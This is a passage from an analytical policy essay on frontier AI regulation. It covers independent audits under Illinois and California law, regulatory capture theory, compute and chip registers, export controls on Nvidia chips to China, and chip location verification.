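Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The other two are California and New York. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), the audit duty does not begin until January 1, 2028. A company that later becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days before the duty applies. The act's thresholds are the same as New York's.

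Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text as one chamber passed it, the developer selects and pays the auditor. The bill forbids the two to hold a financial interest in each other and forbids any payment that depends on the results. Under the signed act, the developer still retains the auditor, according to Skadden.

The payment rule stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report this year. But the developer hires an auditor annually and can choose another one next year, so the auditor still has a reason to give a clean report, and d remains well above zero.

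The audit section does not provide for re-checks. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", and the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These concerns are real, since the files may describe how to steal a model, but the restrictions could make it difficult for a second auditor to reconstruct what the first one saw.

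The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. But the section provides no procedure for disqualifying an auditor who turns out to lack that competence.

The audit covers the developer's safety framework and published reports, but does not specifically include a check of the compute total. A company that wrongly decides it is below 10^26 FLOP hires no auditor. If a developer is already covered, its auditor might notice a second large model for which the developer has published no report, but only if the developer's files show how much compute went into that model.

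### California's registry of auditors

California has passed a law to register the auditors themselves. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law.

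The auditor files its name and contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and its standard procedure. The law includes no examination, and the state's website must say that registration is not an endorsement. Each auditor receives a public registration number, which it must show in its advertising. A client can use the number to check that an auditor is registered, but learns little about the quality of its work.

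The registry has little financial reason to admit bad auditors, because the annual fee cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The auditor's independence is less secure, because the client chooses and pays it, and under the law reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict of interest. However, an auditor may not evaluate its own work, and nobody may audit a company if, in the previous 12 months, they had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit.

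The rule on later employment is weaker. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can apply to the client the day after signing the report.

The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, but CalMatters shows no provision for routine re-checks. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so an investigator could review them. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. If it decides that a licensed accountant in good standing has broken the rules, it must notify the state's accountancy board, which investigates under its own procedures. The law is unclear on whether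 the agency could remove the accountant in the meantime.

California's SB 813 creates a more selective group of auditors, called "independent verification organizations", with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The same agency must set criteria for designating them by January 1, 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that they may accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing them for reasons such as conflicts of interest or false statements in an audit report. They must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the law does not require anyone to repeat their assessments.

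No developer has to hire one. Senator McNerney's office describes the law, which he wrote, as a voluntary framework. The software trade association BSA welcomed the removal of a proposed state commission and minimum standards in August 2026, but still considered the scheme premature.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a 2025 version of the bill would have given civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a private body had certified. This would have made the certificate much more valuable and given developers a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier, much as shipowners look for a lenient flag state. Under the final law, a court may consider the audit but does not have to treat it as decisive.

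| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely | The regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random draw | Central pool | Engineering colleges, 20% of readings | The regulator |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody, under the audit section | No procedure in the audit section |
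| California, AB 1405, from 2029 | The client, among registered auditors | The client | The agency, if it investigates a complaint | The agency; accountants go to their own board |
| California, SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | The client, if it wants a designated auditor | The client | Nobody routinely | The agency |

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives no authority the legal power to make a company keep an auditor whose findings the company dislikes, regardless of who selects and pays the auditor.

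### Expertise and reputation

Public agencies often lack the staff and knowledge to inspect what they regulate, which is the usual argument for private auditors. Gujarat offers some support for it. The regulator there was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and the court introduced private audits because people thought the regulator's inspections had failed.

A lack of expertise is a reason to hire outsiders, but not a reason to let the company under inspection choose them. In the experiment, the engineering colleges supplied the knowledge for the re-checks and did not need to please the plants.

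AI has fewer independent experts, and many of them have worked for the developers or may want to. The shortage is probably worst for judging whether a company manages catastrophic risks well. Checking a compute total takes less specialised knowledge, and a university engineer with the chip-hours and logs could repeat the calculation. Assigning auditors at random each year might also waste effort if a new auditor needs months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client takes a lot of work.

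The other defence of client-paid auditors, that lying would ruin their reputation and their business, depends on whether their clients value accuracy. Investors and the public do, but the company that pays for the audit may prefer an auditor known for leniency. Both preferences seem to have existed in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more. Yet the market as a whole produced unreliable reports, and audit firms that reported accurately under one system misreported under the other at the same time.

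A market with few auditors may do better, because each has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this but note that the credit rating agencies are also few, and their ratings still proved unreliable. Strobl and Xia (2011), which they cite, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

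AI auditors could depend heavily on each client. If ten large developers divided their work equally among five auditors, each auditor would have two clients in this market and could lose half its business there by offending one of them. An accounting firm with thousands of other clients could more easily report honestly, unless it also hoped to sell the developer tax advice.

Illinois could remove most of this pressure without training its own auditors. New York already charges developers to cover the cost of administering its law, and a similar charge in Illinois could fund a central pool that pays for audits. Illinois could then pick each auditor at random from an approved list and hire a different firm to repeat a fifth of the checks. If ten developers each had a $1 million audit every year, the repeat work would add about $2 million a year, or $200,000 per developer. That is 0.04% of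 revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the smallest the law covers.

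## Whether large firms can turn registration to their own advantage

A rule that costs every developer $200,000 takes up forty times as large a share of revenue at a company that earns $500 million as at one that earns $20 billion. Economists have long suspected that large firms welcome such costs, because a rule that is a minor expense for them can keep smaller rivals out. But large firms can also profit from a weak rule, and most of the evidence on AI suggests that companies try to weaken regulation.

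### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler made the best-known version of the argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He starts from the state's power to compel people, which companies lack. An industry could use this power to obtain cash, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. If the state restricts entry instead, the existing firms keep the gain.

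Stigler's example is the American quota on imported oil. It cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argues that refiners chose the quota because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

Voters tolerate this because each loses so little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs 100 million consumers $3 a year each and earns five companies $50 million each. A consumer who spent an afternoon studying the rule would give up time worth more than the $3, while each company could spend millions on lobbying and still profit. The industry can also help politicians get the votes and money they need.

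Applying the argument to AI requires two more premises, one of which is that the companies know more than the officials. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask the dominant technology companies for advice, and those companies have a stake in the answer.

The other premise is that large firms can bear compliance costs more easily. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies cope with the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators do, and many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do good on balance, so a rule that protects incumbents can also protect the public.

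Competition for a scarce licence can also waste money. If five firms have an equal chance of winning a licence worth $100 million, each could reasonably spend up to $20 million on lawyers and lobbyists. Together they might spend the licence's entire value without producing anything useful. A register does not create this contest, because every company that files gets on the list.

### How strong was Stigler's evidence?

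One of Stigler's more striking cases is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by the time he wrote had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. His statistics on occupational licensing are weaker evidence. He looked at when American states first licensed 11 occupations, expecting states to act sooner where an occupation was larger or more concentrated in big cities. These two factors explained 33% of the variation in dates for veterinarians and less than 1% for embalmers, and more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

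In Stigler's 1960 comparison, licensed professions earned an average of $8,741 and unlicensed ones $5,768. But the licensed group included physicians and dentists, and he assumed these professions had also earned more before licensing. To show that a licence raises pay, a researcher would have to track an occupation's pay before and after a state began licensing it, and compare it with pay in the same occupation in a state that did not.

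Stigler's figures on oil import quotas suggest that regulation does not always favour the biggest firms. The smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributes this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now identify the article with that idea. A later essay in ProMarket praises Stigler's contribution but lists five main weaknesses in it, the first being overclaiming.

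### What would prove capture?

Engstrom (2013) observes that the usual definition of capture, policy that moves away from the public interest and towards the industry, assumes that somebody knows what the public interest is. It also requires a guess about what the policy would otherwise have been. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, turn these difficulties into a standard of proof. Anyone who claims capture should:

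- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted with that intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

By this standard, showing that a company benefits from a rule, or had a motive to seek one, does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of federal regulation. Olney predicted that the new commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it shows only what one interested party expected.

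Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry reduces the benefits of a rule, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better served by abolishing the rule or replacing it completely. They call capture "corrosive" when the industry makes regulation less strict or less costly to itself. In their concluding chapter, they say the evidence no longer supports the older view that capture is inevitable and total.

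### Would a compute register keep newcomers out?

How much a register deters newcomers depends largely on its threshold. The table compares the invented $5 million registration burden used earlier with the cost of renting H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation.

| Training run | Rental cost | Registration burden as a share of rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | $14 million | 36% |
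| 10^26 FLOP (New York and California threshold) | $140 million | 3.6% |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | 0.36% |

A newcomer that can afford a training run at New York's threshold is unlikely to abandon it over another 3.6%. The same burden would matter much more at the EU's threshold. Licensing could be a higher barrier at either level, because a newcomer may run out of money while it waits for a decision.

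New York's law requires registration only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The exemption for smaller companies is easier to explain as a public-interest measure than as an attempt by incumbents to keep start-ups out. The largest companies can best afford the paperwork, and incumbents trying to exclude rivals would probably have put the heaviest duties on small companies. The threshold could still discourage a company with $490 million in revenue from growing, but probably not by much.

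For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in government, research and civil society in January and February 2024. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three. In one, an economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. In another, an expert said that AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers.

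The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the experts gave outsiders' views of what companies wanted. The experts also spoke before New York and California passed their laws. Still, they had diverse backgrounds and little obvious reason to excuse the industry.

### Lobbying for a weaker rule

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. The majority were more worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. One described attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, for example, would exempt the earlier test model, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, from automatic notification. This change would help a developer more than a lenient auditor would, because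 it would remove the duty for every model in that range.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts also mentioned that companies gain influence through agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. In 13, they mentioned ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings. Two experts independently cited Cédric O, a former French official who lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped Mistral, the French AI company he had joined.

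*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) gives OpenAI as another example because the company published a paper suggesting that European regulators should interpret the rules on high-risk systems narrowly. OpenAI's paper shows what the company wanted, but not that it succeeded or that a narrow interpretation was bad for the public.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for such tactics in 100 news articles. They counted 249 instances of 27 mechanisms, often accompanied by the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The count partly reflects what journalists choose to report, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They also describe how the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg formed a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly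 policies.

Some AI companies ask for regulation. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some firms may sincerely want to protect the public. Another suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, which would cost it little and force competitors to catch up. Anthropic published its own safety policy in 2023, before California and New York made large developers publish safety frameworks. A company that already has such a policy could support those laws for either reason.

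The company's public support is therefore weak evidence of its motive. A better test is whether it also supports duties it does not already meet, such as an audit by someone it cannot choose. What it asks for in private also matters. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have in recent decades seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, but have often turned existing rules to their advantage. It warns that other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and schools, could also try to influence the regulator.

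The cut in New York's maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level could reflect corrosive capture, or the governor's stated wish to bring the law closer to California's. Proving capture would require evidence that developers sought the cut and that legislators would otherwise have kept the higher figures.

### Who pays New York's AI office?

Large developers pay the costs of the New York AI office that supervises them. If they had captured the office, one would expect it to avoid upsetting them. But one would also expect developers to pay if the office served the public interest, because they create the need for supervision and taxpayers would otherwise have to fund it.

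The fee is consistent with both readings, but it gives developers less power over the office than a client has over an auditor. A strict auditor can lose clients, whereas a developer that objects to the office must still pay as long as it does business covered by the law.

Developers could instead press the legislature to cut the office's budget. If ten companies share its $10.4 million annual cost equally, halving the budget would save each of them $520,000 a year. The office would also have less money for staff to question them, and the companies could defend the cut as thrift.

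The wording published by the New York State Senate charges developers "pro rata" but does not specify the basis for their shares. Equal shares of $1.04 million each would be about 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.005% for one with $20 billion. If the state based the shares on revenue, every company would pay the same percentage and the largest would lose this advantage.

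The fee also gives registered companies a reason to help the office. If two of the ten developers failed to register, the other eight would pay $1.3 million each. Exposing the missing two would save each of the eight $260,000.

### Exemptions from the export rule

The November 2026 export rule gives large American companies a clearer advantage than New York's law does, because it exempts recipients with an American headquarters or parent from its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for a licence decision.

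If American cloud companies had shaped the rule for their own benefit, it would probably exempt them with few conditions. If officials cared mainly about chips reaching China, they would probably exempt the companies they could supervise most easily and still demand information. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the exemption applies only if the exporter files monthly reports, which WilmerHale says must contain detailed product information. American companies also remain subject to the 12 million TPP limit on computing power for restricted companies.

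These conditions fit the security explanation better, though they do not rule out lobbying. Companies with American headquarters can also be dishonest, as the guilty plea by Hao Global of Texas shows. But the United States can prosecute a Texas company much more easily than a Malaysian one, which is a reasonable argument for the exemption.

Holland & Knight reports that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. Security officials might preapprove a company because its controls are reliable or, if they have been captured, because it has good connections. To tell which happened, one would need to know the criteria as well as the list, and whether well-connected companies were preapproved without meeting those criteria.

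The rule also requires contract manufacturers to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the chips' designer is "approved" or "authorized", according to Holland & Knight. Designers headquartered outside Taiwan and certain groups of countries cannot qualify as authorised, so Israeli companies face immediate disruption unless the government has already approved them.

This looks like the entry control that Stigler described, because established designers such as Nvidia could lose some foreign competitors. However, the government has a security reason to check designers. In Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, claims that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. A rule that separates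 designers by country rather than by size fits this concern better than it fits a plan to protect the largest firms, even if the rule protects some of them anyway.

### When a cloud provider checks its competitors

A cloud company that trains its own models may also rent chips to rival developers. If the law requires the company to check large customers, it can learn more about its rivals and may be able to delay them.

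The provider already knows from its billing records how many chips a rival rents and for how long. Through a customer check, it could also learn who owns the rival and, under the export rule, which companies the rival trains models for. The list of clients would be especially useful to the provider's own model team.

Delay could be more harmful. A rival that has already paid for its chips loses money every day they sit idle while the provider asks for another document. If the rival doesn't pay until it gets access, the provider earns nothing from the chips during the delay unless it can use them itself. The provider might accept that loss to launch its own model first.

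A provider acting in good faith might also take longer over a rival's application, because a large training run deserves a more careful check than a small job. A regulator could distinguish this from deliberate delay by comparing how long the provider takes with rivals and with other customers of similar size and risk. It could also set a deadline for the check and forbid the staff who do it from passing information to the provider's own model team. Better still, the customer could send sensitive information directly to the authority.

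### Nvidia's licences to sell to China

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China is the strongest AI case for capture. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow the sales in return for a 25% fee to the US government. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures in November.

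Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as linked to China's military, and they account for 31% of the chips approved. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, the company could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. The November rule, by comparison, requires a licence for a data centre abroad once it gives Chinese companies access to more than 757 H100s.

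Approvals far exceeded actual shipments. Outlook India reports that about ten companies had permission by May but had received no chips, and that in July a Commerce official described shipments as "very few". Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

Officials had approved about 26% of the chips requested, but that rate proves little because some applications may have been pending, and companies that expect officials to cut their requests may ask for more than they need. Large totals are also not new. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported in 2021 that the department had approved 301 licences worth almost $103 billion for two restricted Chinese companies in about six months. BIS warned then that such a snapshot did not show whether its policy was effective.

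The fee is harder to interpret. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 per chip, the 25% fee would earn the government $6.6 billion if exporters shipped all 879,868 approved chips, and nothing from the chips it refused. Nvidia would prefer not to pay the fee, but it would still gain if its profit on each chip exceeded it. A government concerned only with security might charge something to discourage marginal sales, but it would base approval mainly on who the buyer was, and this fee is the same for harmless and dangerous buyers.

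Carpenter and Moss's first requirement is an account of the public interest. In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests using the statute's intent. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* quotes a letter in which Representative Gregory Meeks cites the 2018 export-control law's policy of restricting exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country". Meeks adds that the Justice Department had recently called H200-type chips "integral to modern military applications".

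By that measure, approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list look bad, and so would any sales through New Matrix and Maginfra, the companies with empty offices. But according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), Trump argued that H200 sales to China would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. He would be wrong if, for example, Chinese companies bought H200s and just as many domestic chips as before. Too few H200s have been delivered to test this properly yet.

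The second requirement, a shift towards the industry, is easier to meet. Reuters called the decision a "marked break with precedent" from both the Biden administration and Trump's first term. In January 2026 the department replaced its presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review. But Carpenter and Moss define capture as a consistent or repeated change of direction, and in November the government moved the other way by tightening its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, probably reducing Nvidia's sales somewhat.

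The best evidence for the third requirement, action and intent, comes from a weak source. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) says that in January, Nvidia's general counsel told more than a dozen officials writing the export terms that he had met Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, and that "He wants this to go fast", presumably meaning the president.

If that account is accurate, Nvidia pressed officials while they were writing the terms of its sales. But Trump had announced the sales a month earlier, so the meeting could have affected only the terms and the pace. Showing that Nvidia caused the shift itself would require evidence of what it asked for before December and some reason to think that Trump would otherwise have refused.

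## Checking a registration against independent records

An authority that has only the developer's own filing is in a weak position, whether the developer lies in that filing or lobbies for a register that requires little information. If a cloud provider also reports the developer's compute, a developer that understates it must persuade the provider to do the same or hope that nobody compares the two reports.

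If a developer lies alone, a second record raises q, the chance of detection, in the inequality for evasion, B > P + qF. If it recruits partners instead, it has to pay them, which raises P. In the earlier example, a developer that paid one partner $1 million gained from evasion if the chance of detection was below 20%. If a server maker, a data centre operator and a cloud provider all hold records, the developer has to pay three partners $1 million each, and it gains only if the chance of detection is below 10%. More partners also mean more people who could reveal the evasion or make a mistake.

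### What tax offices have learned

Tax offices have tested the value of a second record more thoroughly than anyone else. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, and the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. Because they were chosen at random, the audits show how much both ordinary and suspicious-looking taxpayers evade.

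An earlier version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the tax authority, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. About 95% of all income had a third-party report. If these rates held across all income, the other 5% would account for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion.

Third-party reporting was not random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between salaried workers and business owners. Auditors can also miss cash income, which would make the true gap wider. But a gap of more than a hundredfold is hard to explain by differences in honesty alone.

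*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested the effect more directly in Chile, using value-added tax. A firm there pays 19% of the difference between its sales and its purchases. Suppose a carpenter buys timber for 100 pesos and sells a table for 250. He pays tax on 150 pesos if he has a receipt for the timber, and on 250 if he doesn't. So he insists on a receipt, which makes it harder for the timber merchant to hide the sale. The family that buys the table has no tax to deduct and may not care about a receipt.

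The tax authority sent about 102,000 randomly chosen firms a letter warning of a higher chance of audit. Over the next four months, the median VAT payment rose by 7.6%. Among firms that sold both to consumers and to other businesses, the letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the share that declared higher consumer sales than a year earlier, but barely changed the share that declared higher sales to businesses. Pomeranz infers that the firms had already been declaring their business sales more honestly, because business customers kept receipts.

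A smaller experiment showed that the receipts do little by themselves. Half of 5,600 small firms suspected of evasion received notice of an audit. Their suppliers then declared more tax, but their customers did not. The suppliers' sales were already recorded in the small firms' purchase books, so an audit could reveal any sale that a supplier had hidden. Before the notice, the suppliers had apparently thought that nobody would check. Because of delays and an earthquake, the authority audited only about 27% of the firms, but those with and without notice remained similar.

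The New York coverage memorandum and the customer checks that chip exporters keep are like those purchase books. They may deter a lie if the company expects an inspector to read them, but probably not otherwise.

Compute registers also lack the conflict of interest that makes value-added tax work. The carpenter and the merchant want opposite things on the receipt, but a developer and its cloud provider may both prefer a low figure. Ordinary business taxes could create some of this conflict, because a developer wants an invoice to deduct the cost. At the hypothetical price of $2 per H100-hour, a $140 million invoice would show that the customer could have passed New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But tax secrecy might prevent an AI office from seeing the invoice.

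### Moving the lie somewhere else

Ecuador's tax authority told firms that other records showed more revenue than they had declared. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that most of these firms did not respond. Those that responded raised their declared revenue, matching the authority's figure when it gave them one, but they also claimed higher costs, which nobody else had reported. The 2014 version of the study estimated that claimed costs rose by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, leaving 4 cents to tax.

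A developer could do the same with any part of its compute total that the cloud bill does not cover. Suppose the bill shows 10 million H100-hours, or 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The developer cannot deny the hours, but it can claim that 30% of them went on failed experiments, which would bring the training total just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The claim may well be true, since developing a model can take several times the compute of the final run.

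Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reports alone are unlikely to strengthen tax collection in poor countries, but could become useful as they cover more transactions and officials get better at checking everything else. For compute, the cloud provider could use the technical data it already collects to report the type of work as well as the hours. The developer would then need evidence for the experiments it claimed.

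Developers can lawfully move some compute out of the training total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research on developers who transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, or who reduce training compute by having the finished model compute more when it answers questions. In such cases, all the records could match and the training total would still understate what the model can do.

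### When the chips and the declared FLOP disagree

An authority with a register of chips can check whether they could have performed the declared work. Suppose a developer registers 10,000 H100s and declares one training run that lasted 100 days. At a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, the most these chips could do in 16-bit numbers is

10,000 × 8,640,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP

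At 40% utilisation they would perform 3.4 × 10^25. The table shows what an official could infer from different declarations.

| Declared total | Share of the chips' peak | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 140% | More chips, a longer run, 8-bit numbers or an error |
| 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | The filing and the register agree |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 11% | Idle chips, other work or undeclared training |

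These chips could not perform the highest declared amount of computation using 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers would double their peak speed, but they would still have to sustain 70% of that peak. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the run would need about 35,000 chips, so the official should ask where the other 25,000 are. The developer may have rented them lawfully, or it may have registered its model honestly while hiding that a front company bought some of the chips.

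The lowest declaration is harder to challenge. At 40% utilisation, the chips would need only 26 days to perform 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer can say the chips served customers or stood idle for the other 74 days.

The official can check the claim that the chips stood idle against the electricity meter. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts when busy, including its share of the server and cooling, the cluster draws 14 megawatts and uses about 34 million kilowatt-hours in 100 days. A reading close to that amount would show that the chips had been working, but not that they were training, because serving customers uses electricity too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has published an estimate of how often power readings would misclassify other work as AI training. The official would still need the cloud provider's technical data or, if the developer owns the chips,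 the developer's logs.

Electricity use is better for finding large sites than for enforcing small limits. According to the National Law Review, BIS guidance in May 2025 drew exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. On the same assumption, a site of that size could run about 7,100 H100s, more than nine times as many as the November 2026 rule lets a data centre provide to restricted companies without a licence.

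If a developer designs its own chips and trains in its own data centres, there are no bills from an outside cloud provider to check its registration against. The authority would have to rely on the chip manufacturer for the number of chips delivered and on the electricity company for the site's power use.

### Registering and locating chips

A chip register would give each advanced chip an identifier and record its owners and locations from the factory to its destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such a register as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres, so the authority could start with a short list of suppliers.

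Chile's tax authority stamps and numbers receipts in advance, and a firm has to explain any missing number during an audit. Chip serial numbers could be used the same way. If a distributor bought 1,000 chips and its customers registered 900, the registration authority could ask about the other 100 by serial number. This would expose distributors and front companies whose chips disappear. But smugglers can replace printed labels, as workers allegedly did in Operation Gatekeeper, so the identifier should be stored inside the chip and protected by cryptography.

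An identifier shows which chip it is, but the owner could still lie about where it is. To check the location, a trusted server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes t seconds, the distance d between them must satisfy

d ≤ 300,000 × t ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. The chip could still be in Singapore, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow network can make an honest owner's chip look too far away, but a smuggler can make a chip look closer only by copying its key or finding another way to answer for it.

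*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that several dozen servers might be enough for the whole system, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. Software-based methods are possible in the near term, but hardware that could resist determined tampering needs more research.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already sells something similar, software called Fleet Intelligence that collects data from servers and can show where each chip is operating. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch off a chip and that customers could choose whether to install it when it came out. A smuggler could therefore decline to install it.

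On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. The company has not said what happens to a customer that refuses.

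TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that Nvidia has not said how many chips the requirement applies to, so little can be inferred about coverage from the number of chips. That number is about a ninth of what the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the Fleet Intelligence software runs on Nvidia's three latest chip generations, but only the two newest can prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The oldest generation includes the H100 and H200, the chips involved in Operation Gatekeeper.

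Even a chip's correct location would not identify its user, because a data centre can change customers without moving any chips. Location checks can therefore expose a hardware reseller that sends chips abroad, but not a cloud reseller that rents them to someone else.

The Megaspeed case illustrates this limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one". The government blacklisted Megaspeed anyway. The count may have been right, but it could not show who owned Megaspeed or who used its machines. Megaspeed was also a major Nvidia customer, so the authority would want to repeat the count itself.

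### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved would also make manufacturers share credible information about diverted chips.

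By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). The act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century. The version of the defence bill that the House had passed earlier contained no comparable chip restrictions (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

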